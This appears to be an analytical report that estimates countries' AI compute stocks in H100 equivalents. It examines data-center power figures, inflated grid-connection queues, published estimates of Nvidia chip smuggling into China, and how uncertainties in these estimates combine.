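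Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because the IEA builds its electricity estimates from server shipments. Converting its AI total back into chips mostly recovers the shipment data. Meter readings would be independent evidence, but Ireland's don't separate AI from other computing.

### Equal megawatts, unequal compute

The last two rows of the table show how much chip efficiency matters. Epoch's estimates come to about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Abilene and about 480 at Horinger. Huawei's Ascend chips do fewer operations per watt, so a country that relied on them would need about 2.6 times as much IT power for the same compute.

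Less efficient cooling can widen the gap. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that China's average PUE fell to 1.48 by the end of a three-year government plan, and that large data centers had a target of 1.25 by 2025. At a PUE of 1.25, a gigawatt of facility power leaves 800 MW for the computers, enough for about 380,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio. At a PUE of 1.145 and Abilene's ratio, the same gigawatt supports almost 1.1 million H100e.

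Comparing national totals for data-center electricity greatly understates the US lead in AI compute. US data centers draw about 1.4 times as much power as Chinese ones, according to the official Chinese figure, but Epoch's shares of 72% and 10% imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. Both ratios can be correct. For example, if AI's share of data-center power were twice as high in the United States, and each watt used for AI supported 2.5 times as much compute there, the US lead would be 1.4 × 2 × 2.5 = 7.

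AI's share of data-center power is probably lower in China. If the country had 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and each used as much power as Horinger's, they would draw about 4.4 GW at 70% load and a PUE of 1.48. That is 22% of the 19 GW average data-center draw, and the true share is probably lower because many of China's chips are more efficient Nvidia models.

### Announced, permitted, connected, built and filled

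A headline number of gigawatts can describe a project at any of several stages:

| Stage | What exists |
|---|---|
| Announced | A plan |
| Permitted | Official permission to build or run equipment |
| Connected | A grid connection of an agreed size |
| Built | Buildings with power supply and cooling |
| Filled | Servers installed and switched on |

Only filled capacity provides any compute. Permits can be particularly misleading, as with xAI's permit for 41 turbines, none of which it had installed.

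A data center's grid connection is usually much larger than its load. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers use only around half of their connection capacity, because they need spare capacity for equipment failures and maintenance. The 192 TWh they used in 2024 is an average of 22 GW, so half utilization would imply about 44 GW of connections. According to the IEA, operators also often request a larger connection than they need at first, then install servers gradually.

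Built capacity also exceeds what data centers draw. Rystad Energy puts China's installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025, while the official figure of 170 TWh a year works out to an average draw of 19 GW, or 61% of capacity. In the EU, the average draw of 7 GW is about 62% of the 12 GW installed. Even a full data center draws less than its maximum most of the time, so these percentages don't show how full the buildings are. If the 32 GW is IT power, China's data centers could draw 47 GW with cooling included, and the average draw would be 41% of that.

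### Why grid queues exaggerate

Developers have good reasons to request more grid connections than they will use. Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW data center. It doesn't know which utility will connect it soonest, so it applies to four and plans to drop three applications later. The queues then contain 2 GW for a single 500 MW project. If a rival developer hopes to win the same tenant and also applies for 500 MW, the total rises to 2.5 GW. Each utility sees only its own applications, and developers often file under the names of holding companies, so an analyst who adds up the queues may not recognize the duplicates.

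In Texas, large electricity users, mostly data centers, had asked the grid operator ERCOT for 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In their central forecast, Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers in the whole United States will need about 104 GW of additional connections between 2024 and 2030. Even if that forecast is far too low, most of the Texas requests probably won't become data centers by 2030.

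Projects that generate their own power avoid the queue, but many of them are also far from construction. According to Kauf, developers in the United States have proposed or are working on 47 GW of on-site gas power for data centers. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that work on the ground has started at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such power worldwide by 2030.

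The 47 GW would also overstate the data centers' demand even if developers built all of it. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so 47 GW could supply 28 to 36 GW of data centers.

In the United Kingdom, an extreme case, developers have proposed 140 data-center schemes that could need 50 GW in total, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand of 45 GW, which includes existing data centers. If existing data centers made up 2.5% of that peak, the same as their share of electricity consumption in the EU, they would draw about 1.1 GW. Even at Ireland's 23% share, they would draw about 10 GW.

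The headline figure of 50 GW is therefore probably at least five times what British data centers draw, and could be more than 40 times. An analyst who mistook it for working AI capacity and converted it at Abilene's ratio of compute to facility power would estimate that the United Kingdom had 43 million H100e, more than twice what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

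## Smuggled and grey-market chips

Smuggled chips add to Nvidia's revenue and draw power, but the records that link chips to countries list them under the wrong country or omit them. Analysts have to infer their number from the part of the trade that becomes public. Some of the evidence concerns diversion, in which chips are redirected from their declared buyer or destination to a prohibited one. The rest concerns resale on China's grey market, where selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal and many sellers advertise.

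The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on diversion and one on resale, which should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to leave its legal route and then reach a user in China. If a Chinese company smuggles chips for itself through a shell company, Epoch counts the transfer from the shell company as a resale.

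### The public cases

Epoch's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 has 12 entries, but two of them account for about 90% of the compute:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten others | about 28,000 | about 28,000 |
| Epoch's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

US prosecutors charged people working for Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch assumes that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s and the rest were each roughly equal to an H100, for an average of about 1.75 H100e per chip. If none were B200s, the total would be only 80,000 H100e.

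Prosecutors gave a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say servers worth $510 million reached China. At the same ratio of compute to dollars, that is 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, so Epoch's model uses a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, or they might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia's count didn't cover. Epoch's model therefore allows for between zero and 50,000 diverted chips. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, according to Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026). PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts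 internal probe* (2026) reports that outside lawyers are leading an internal investigation.

Adding up news reports can easily count the same case twice. Quartz reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Two of the smaller entries on Epoch's list, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to exactly that amount, so they probably both refer to the Singapore case.

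Estimating chip counts from dollar values is also harder for smuggled goods because resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. One broker handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each. An analyst who knew only the value of the order and divided it by Nvidia's average price of about $25,000 would get 4,800 chips, twice the actual number.

### How the detection rate changes the total

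The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that appears in a public case or report. If every allegation were true, an analyst could estimate the total by dividing:

**total smuggled = compute in public cases ÷ detection rate**

| Detection rate | Total from 282,000 H100e in public cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e |

Epoch's median detection rate is about 25%, but its diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e, less than half of the 1.1 million in the table. The difference arises because Epoch discounts the cases before dividing. A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range:

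| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, at 75% of the alleged amount | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, at 50% | 56,000 |
| Ten others, in full | 28,000 |
| Sum | 190,000 |
| Multiply by 80%, Epoch's median for the accuracy of the reports | 152,000 |
| Divide by a detection rate of 25% | 610,000 |

The result is still 15% above Epoch's median, probably because the model draws from whole distributions and applies some discounts to the smaller cases too. With the same discounts, detection rates of 80% and 10% would give 190,000 and 1.5 million H100e, close to the limits of Epoch's 90% interval for diversion (180,000 to 1.6 million). Uncertainty about detection could therefore account for most of that interval's width.

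Epoch gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the actual model, because the median of a log-normal distribution is the square root of the product of the two limits, and √(10% × 60%) is 24.5%. A range of 10% to 80% would have a median of 28%, which would lower the estimated total by about 13%.

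Neither range comes from measurements of chip smuggling. Epoch based its choice partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments that nobody intercepted at the time. That is a good argument for a rate well above the share of shipments that customs officers seize, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 15% and 50%.

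The detection rate can also jump when a single case becomes public. Before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, the other cases on Epoch's list totaled about 141,000 H100e. An analyst who divided that total by 25% would have got half the later estimate, although the amount of smuggling was the same. The indictment came long after US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary, and other investigations may also be under way without a public indictment.

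### Counting sellers in China

Epoch's resale estimate starts from the number of sellers:

**total smuggled = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that vendors handle**

For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, based mainly on a Wall Street Journal report of more than 70 distributors and a New York Times report of nearly 100 stores. Reporters had direct contact with only 25 of the distributors and 11 of the stores. For 2025, when fewer reports gave vendor counts, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200.

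The volume per vendor is even less certain, with a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If volumes follow a log-normal distribution, the median vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700 because a few very large vendors raise it. Epoch also estimates that vendors handle 82% of smuggled chips, while the other 18% go to users who arrange their own imports.

Seventy-five vendors is close to the middle of Epoch's range for 2024. If each sold 1,600 chips, the total would be 120,000, or 146,000 after dividing by 82%. If each sold 2,700, the adjusted total would be 247,000. Epoch's published median for 2024, which also reflects the diversion evidence, is 169,000 chips.

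The width of the interval depends on whether vendors' volumes rise and fall together. If a simulation draws one volume and applies it to all 75 vendors, the total could be anywhere from about 15,000 chips (75 × 204) to 900,000 (75 × 12,000). If it instead draws a separate volume for each vendor, high and low values mostly cancel out, and the total looks far more certain than the evidence justifies. Epoch's model is a compromise that combines a shared change for the whole market with some variation between vendors.

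A Financial Times report had a large effect on the estimate for 2025. It found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months after the United States banned the H20, with a single seller, Gate of the Era, accounting for almost $400 million. Epoch converts $1 billion in sales into about 24,000 chips, so Gate of the Era would have sold nearly 10,000 in a quarter, or 38,000 a year. Epoch raised its upper limit for vendors' volumes in that period to 40,000 chips a year.

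The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It is based on less evidence than the diversion estimate. The resale deals that Epoch quantifies total only about 53,000 H100e, 44,000 of which come from the Financial Times report. The remaining 650,000 or so depend on assumptions about how many vendors there were and how much each sold.

Listings offer another way to estimate the size of the market. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how much stock sellers advertised. Server listings offered about 1,200 GPUs on average, and card listings about 400. Together the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. If two brokers advertise the same shipment, its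 chips count twice. Stock also isn't the same as annual sales, because a dealer who holds 1,000 chips might sell that many every month or never sell them.

### Averaging the two estimates

Epoch combines the estimates by taking random results from each simulation and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, because both distributions have long upper tails.

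For example, suppose each side has three equally likely results: 200,000, 500,000 and 1.5 million. Both medians are 500,000, but averaging every possible pair gives nine results with a median of 850,000, because one high value raises the average of any pair it belongs to.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low result from one estimate is usually averaged with a higher one from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limit of either estimate. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the two estimates were independent, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and other chips probably do too.

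The Financial Times report and the Supermicro case may count many of the same servers. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025 could have resold for $765 million to $1.02 billion at Epoch's markups, enough to account for most or all of the newspaper's $1 billion. The overlap is probably smaller, since the newspaper also mentions servers from Dell and Asus.

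If Epoch had pooled the results instead of averaging them, the combined median would be between 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The lower limit would be between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper limit between 1.6 and 2.3 million. A more cautious estimate from the same evidence is therefore about 600,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, but its diversion estimate gives about a one-in-five chance of a lower total if the estimate has a roughly log-normal distribution.

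### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria, then used the CNAS figure as a starting point for 2025. Epoch AI compared their medians with its own:

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
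| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The medians for 2024 and 2025 don't add up exactly to the median for both years. Epoch's estimate for both years is 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in compute, because it assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumed that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% for CNAS, and that the rest were older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The Financial Times report and the Supermicro case both support a large share of Blackwells.

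The rough agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. Epoch took its range for the number of vendors in 2024, and most of its range for sales per vendor, from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS figure, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's method for converting chips to H100e. If the newspapers overestimated the number of active vendors in 2024, all three estimates would be too high. The diversion cases are the main evidence in Epoch's estimate that doesn't come from CNAS.

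Epoch also publishes quarterly figures. It calculated those for 2024 by dividing the year's total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so they don't show when smuggling rose or fell within the year.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Mirror data, which compare two countries' records of the same trade, provide evidence that doesn't depend on counts of sellers or on a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports to China. Juniewicz found the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

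Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because an importer in China has little reason to hide restricted chips from Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia has more. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, which added to exporters' reasons to hide them.

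If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at normal prices, it would equal about 93,000 H100e in H100 servers or 134,000 H100e in GB300 servers, which is 14% to 20% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. If importers declared resale prices twice as high as normal, these figures would be halved.

Mirror records often disagree for ordinary reasons, though:

- **Route.** A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore may be a Chinese import from Malaysia but a Malaysian export to Singapore.
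- **Transit.** Many countries leave goods that only pass through a port or free-trade zone out of their export figures.
- **Classification.** One customs office may record a server where the other records computer parts.
- **Freight and timing.** Import values usually include shipping and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Freight costs and timing can't explain why one figure is six times the other, but shipping through a third place could. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the same effect in trade between China and the United States, where goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally made recorded American imports higher than China's reported exports.

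Malaysia also makes enough servers for this explanation to be plausible. TrendForce (2025) reports that a new Supermicro plant in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At an illustrative price of $200,000 for an ordinary rack, the plant could produce $12 billion of servers a year. Chinese buyers would have needed to buy only a fraction of that to account for the gap.

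More detailed records could help distinguish the two explanations. If Malaysian exports to Singapore and Hong Kong rose by about as much as China's imports from Malaysia, routing through those two places would be the more likely cause of the gap. The average price per server would be even more useful, because AI servers cost so much more than ordinary ones. The gap in the totals alone makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely but doesn't measure it.

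### Purchase records and seizures

In *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

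At $25,000 per chip, those shipments contained about 540 chips. Adding the university purchases brings the total to about 600, or roughly 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch's estimate. The two results don't conflict, because the purchase records covered only six months and Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, some of which were part of much larger contracts. The findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they provide almost no information about how many do.

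Construction plans suggest much larger numbers. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. That would be a quarter of Epoch's cumulative chip count. But the companies may have ended up with fewer chips or different ones.

Unlike chips in other cases, seized chips should be left out of China's stock, because they never reach China. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If each server held eight chips, that is 576 chips to exclude. In October Malaysia announced another interception, worth $12.2 million. The shippers had declared the servers as computer components in June and as electric components in October, so an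 analyst who looked only at the customs code for servers would have missed both shipments.

### Later prosecutions and Nvidia's reply

Several cases became public around the time of Epoch's estimate or later. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second American case from March 2026, involving $170 million of equipment, that isn't on Epoch's list. In October, US authorities arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

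At the Supermicro case's ratio of compute to dollars, the $300 million of California servers would contain about 17,000 H100e. It would probably be wrong to add that to the 282,000 in Epoch's list and divide by 25%, which would raise the simple estimate by 68,000. Epoch's estimate already includes smuggled compute that hadn't yet been detected, which at a 25% detection rate is three quarters of the total. If the California servers were part of that, the total stays the same and the detection rate rises to 26.5%. New cases should raise the total only if they are larger or more frequent than the estimate implied.

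Some later cases involve servers that analysts have already counted. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) connects them to the American Supermicro case, so adding the two cases together would probably count the same servers twice.

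Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, contradicted him. Huang's argument may hold for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, but an eight-chip server weighs far less. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that after the Supermicro indictment, Nvidia said strict compliance was a priority and Supermicro suspended the accused employees.

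Even a physical inspection may not establish how many chips are missing. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used dummy equipment to pass audits, so a count that matches the import records is weaker evidence that no chips are missing unless the inspector also checked that the machines worked.

### Transit countries look bigger than they are

Smuggling doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sale before anyone diverted the chip. Epoch's 660,000 H100e are already part of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. What changes is the division among countries. Suppose smugglers moved 200,000 H100e from a transit country to China without either country recording it:

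| | Recorded stock | True stock |
|---|---|---|
| Transit country | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| China | 1.4 million | 1.6 million |
| Rest of the world | 18.1 million | 18.1 million |
| World | 20 million | 20 million |

In this example, the records overstate the transit country's compute by two thirds but understate China's by only an eighth. An error that is modest relative to China's total can make a small country's figure almost useless.

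An analyst needs to know the route of smuggled chips as well as their volume to correct the transit country's total. Subtracting all 660,000 H100e from Malaysia would be a mistake, because the public cases and shipping records also involve Taiwan, Vietnam and India. If the whole trade gap came from smuggling, Malaysia's share of the correction would be closer to 100,000 H100e, or less if China-bound servers never entered Malaysia's import figures.

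A surge in imports doesn't show how many of the chips later left the country. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. The figures added to suspicion that chips were being sent on to China. But Malaysia was also building very large data centers, including the Nusajaya campus, which had 584,000 H100e by October 2026.

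Power estimates can provide a better check. At the power per H100e of OpenAI's Abilene campus, 500,000 H100e would need about 400 MW of IT power. If satellite images and utility records showed only 250 MW of suitable capacity in the whole country, about 190,000 H100e would be unaccounted for. Some of those chips might still be in boxes, so the analyst would have to check again after a few months.

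Governments in transit countries may not have better figures. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers.

China can also be a transit country. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Their advertisements don't prove that any sales took place. If chips were resold to Russia, counting every chip that reached a Chinese dealer as part of China's stock would overstate that stock and leave those chips out of Russia's.

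### Rented chips stay where they are

Chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad aren't smuggled, and Epoch's estimate leaves them out. If a Malaysian site rents 30,000 B200s (75,000 H100e) to a Chinese company, the chips belong in Malaysia's stock, and an analyst who also adds them to China's counts them twice.

The distinction also matters when inspectors can't find all the chips a cloud company has imported. If the company has Chinese customers, that alone doesn't show that the missing chips went to China, because the company could serve those customers from Malaysia.

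When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, US rules generally allowed this kind of renting. New restrictions in November cover remote access as well as exports, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that they may endanger Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand. Even if some of those data centers lost customers, the chips already installed there would still be part of Malaysia's stock.

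## How wide the error bars are

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 15%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what analysts count and when. Even after adjusting for those differences, the top of a reasonable range for China is about twice the bottom.

### Reconciling the figures for China

The lowest estimate of China's share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's ownership data. It includes about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips bought through official channels and 700,000 H100e of Huawei Ascends. Adding AMD's and Cambricon's chips brings China's legal imports and domestic production to roughly 1.2 million H100e.

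The world total was about 20 million H100e by Epoch's sales count. It would be nearer 22 million if the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is roughly 3% of the world's stock, as Epoch AI puts it. The calculations below use 22 million, which also leaves some room for the chip families missing from the sales count:

- **Without smuggled chips:** 1.2 ÷ 22 = 5.5%
- **With smuggled chips:** (1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 22 = 8.5%

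The smuggled chips change only the numerator, because Nvidia's sales already include them.

| Figure | China's share | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5% | No smuggled or rented chips |
| The same with smuggled chips | 8–9% | |
| Epoch AI, from customs records, October 2026 | about 10% | Counts by location, later date |
| ChinaTalk, early 2026 | about 13% | Includes chips rented abroad |
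| Cluster list, March 2025 | about 15% | 16-bit speeds, uneven coverage |

Differences in coverage may explain part of the gap between 8.5% and the customs-based 10%. ChinaTalk counts about 160,000 H100e from Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon and other Chinese designers that Epoch's sales data leave out. Adding them would raise China's share to 9.2%. Customs codes also group AI servers with ordinary computers, which could push the customs figure up.

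The later date probably doesn't explain the gap. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the existing stock, so China's share is unlikely to have risen much. Mixing dates can still cause large errors, because quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If chipmakers sold 9 million H100e in that half-year, China's December stock of 1.86 million would be only 6% of the world total in June.

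ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million that Chinese companies can use in data centers abroad. Without those, the total is 1.8 million, or 8.3% of the world total. That nearly matches the 8.5% above, but only because ChinaTalk counts more domestic chips and fewer smuggled ones, and these differences offset each other.

Estimates of smuggling differ partly because they convert chips to H100e differently. ChinaTalk treats CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, because it reasons that smugglers would choose the best chips. Epoch converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e, because CNAS assumed that a third of the chips were slower A100s.

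The choice of units also explains much of China's 15% share in the cluster list. Measured in H100e, China's share of the same list is no more than 11%. A later tally, Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, uses 16-bit speeds and still gives China only 10.8%, compared with 77.6% for the United States.

Even the ratio between the two countries depends on who processes the list. Chinese capacity is 14% of American capacity in that tally, 20% in the original study and 26% in the Federal Reserve staff's figures for July 2025. All three start from Epoch's database, so the differences must come from which version each used and which entries each included.

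*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) makes the highest recent claim about smuggling, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. As IT power, 1.5 GW would be about 1.0 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, at 1,472 watts each, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s, at 2,080 watts each. As the rated power of the chips alone, it would be 2.1 to 3.1 million. The claim dates from December 2026, while Epoch's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million stops at the end of 2025. Both could be right only if the 1.5 GW is IT power or smugglers moved a great many chips in 2026.

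There is some evidence that AI servers reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Servers that China recorded as coming from those countries averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate this suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At GB300 prices, that would be about 460,000 H100 equivalents.

### A range for China's total

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in how much compute is physically in China. With the other 1.2 million H100e held fixed, Epoch's interval for smuggling gives these results for the end of 2025:

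| Smuggled | China's total | Share of the world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5 million | 7% | 19% |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 35% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million | 13% | 57% |

Under the more cautious estimate that 200,000 to 2 million H100e were smuggled into China, the country's total would be 1.4 to 3.2 million H100e, or 6% to 15% of the world's.

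The world total matters less for China's share. If it were 15% higher or lower, China's central share would be 7.4% or 10%.

### How errors combine

The 1.2 million is uncertain too, so the full range for China depends on how its error combines with the error in smuggling. When errors are independent, some are usually high while others are low, and they partly cancel in a sum. ChinaTalk's estimate is a good example because it gives a range for each part:

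| Part (thousands of H100e) | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 395 | 460 | 570 |
| Domestic chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
| Simple sum | 1,749 | 2,842 | 4,815 |
| Sum if errors are independent | about 2,230 | 2,842 | about 4,040 |

ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly the sum of the ranges for the four parts, so its ends correspond to all four being at their low limits or all four at their high limits. If the errors are independent, the combined error on the high side is √(110² + 196² + 893² + 774²) ≈ 1,200 thousand, which gives an upper limit of about 4.0 million.

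The last two errors may offset each other even more than this. If a Malaysian cloud company's missing chips turn out to be in China, the smuggled total rises, but fewer chips are left in Malaysia for Chinese companies to rent. The total compute available to Chinese companies could then be more certain than how it is split between China and other countries.

Uncertainty about legal and domestic chips adds little to the uncertainty about smuggling. By the same method, ChinaTalk's ranges for those chips combine to about 350,000 H100e below the median and 225,000 above it. Including them widens China's range from 1.5–2.8 million to about 1.4–2.8 million H100e. The upper limit hardly moves because squaring the errors makes the largest one count for most of the total.

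Errors shared by several estimates don't cancel when the estimates are added. Epoch's four quarterly estimates for H100s and H200s in 2024 each have an interval of about 16% either way, and they add up to 2.67 million chips. Epoch uses one price range for the whole year, so if the price is too low in the first quarter, it is probably too low in the others. In the extreme case, the error for the year is 430,000 chips, or 16%. If the four errors were independent, the year's total would be uncertain by only 217,000 chips, or 8%.

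Multiplying uncertain numbers produces lopsided ranges. Suppose an analyst finds 500,000 H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad and doubles it to allow for clusters nobody has found. If the count and the multiplier could each be too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, and their errors are independent, the result is 1 million with a range of about 620,000 to 1.6 million, which extends about 600,000 above the estimate but only 380,000 below it.

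A long upper tail also pulls the average above the median. Epoch's estimate of smuggling from resale evidence has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. If the distribution is log-normal, its average is about 930,000. An official who wants the most likely scale of smuggling therefore needs a different number from one who wants the expected amount.

Estimates made by subtraction are the riskiest, because the result can be small while the errors stay large. Nanos and colleagues argue that many more GPUs leave the supply chain than anyone reports installing outside China, and that the difference points to smuggling. But if the world has 20 million H100e and analysts overlook 5% of that total in data centers outside China, the difference would be about a million H100e without any smuggling. Chips in transit or in storage would add to it.

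### Intervals from data and intervals from judgment

Two 90% intervals can look alike even if one summarizes measurements and the other an analyst's opinion. All published intervals for national totals rely at least partly on judgment, but how much varies a lot.

Epoch AI's interval for CoreWeave is among those based most directly on data. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, as well as its capacity in each quarter of 2025. From these figures Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way.

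Even this interval is probably too narrow. Epoch's rough check, using the ratio of compute to power at OpenAI's Abilene campus, gave 734,000 H100e. That is only 6% below the main estimate but outside the interval. The simulation varies the mix of chips, the delivery lag and the power per chip, but keeps other assumptions fixed, such as that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power.

Nvidia's revenue is data, but the price ranges applied to it involve judgment. Epoch AI thought the evidence pointed to $35,000–40,000 for a GB200 but used $33,000–42,000, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening".

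Epoch's intervals for Huawei are based mostly on judgment. Epoch estimates 100,000 Ascend 910Bs for each of the first three quarters of 2024, with limits of 87,500 and 125,000, and describes the intervals in its notes as "relatively unprincipled". They are about as narrow as the ones for Nvidia's H100, although Huawei publishes no sales figures. Even at the lower limit, those three quarters total 262,500 chips. Taken literally, the intervals would therefore rule out the 200,000 that the Financial Times, another well-informed source, reported for the whole year.

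Smuggling estimates take chip counts from case reports, but the detection rate is largely a guess. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute in a similar way, starting from reported clusters, such as ByteDance's with Oracle in Malaysia, and applying a multiplier for undiscovered ones. It claims confidence in its total only to within an order of magnitude, which is much less precise than its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million implies.

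Some estimates have no interval. Epoch's table gave none for Amazon's Trainium chips in early 2024, only a note describing how confident the analyst was.

### When methods agree

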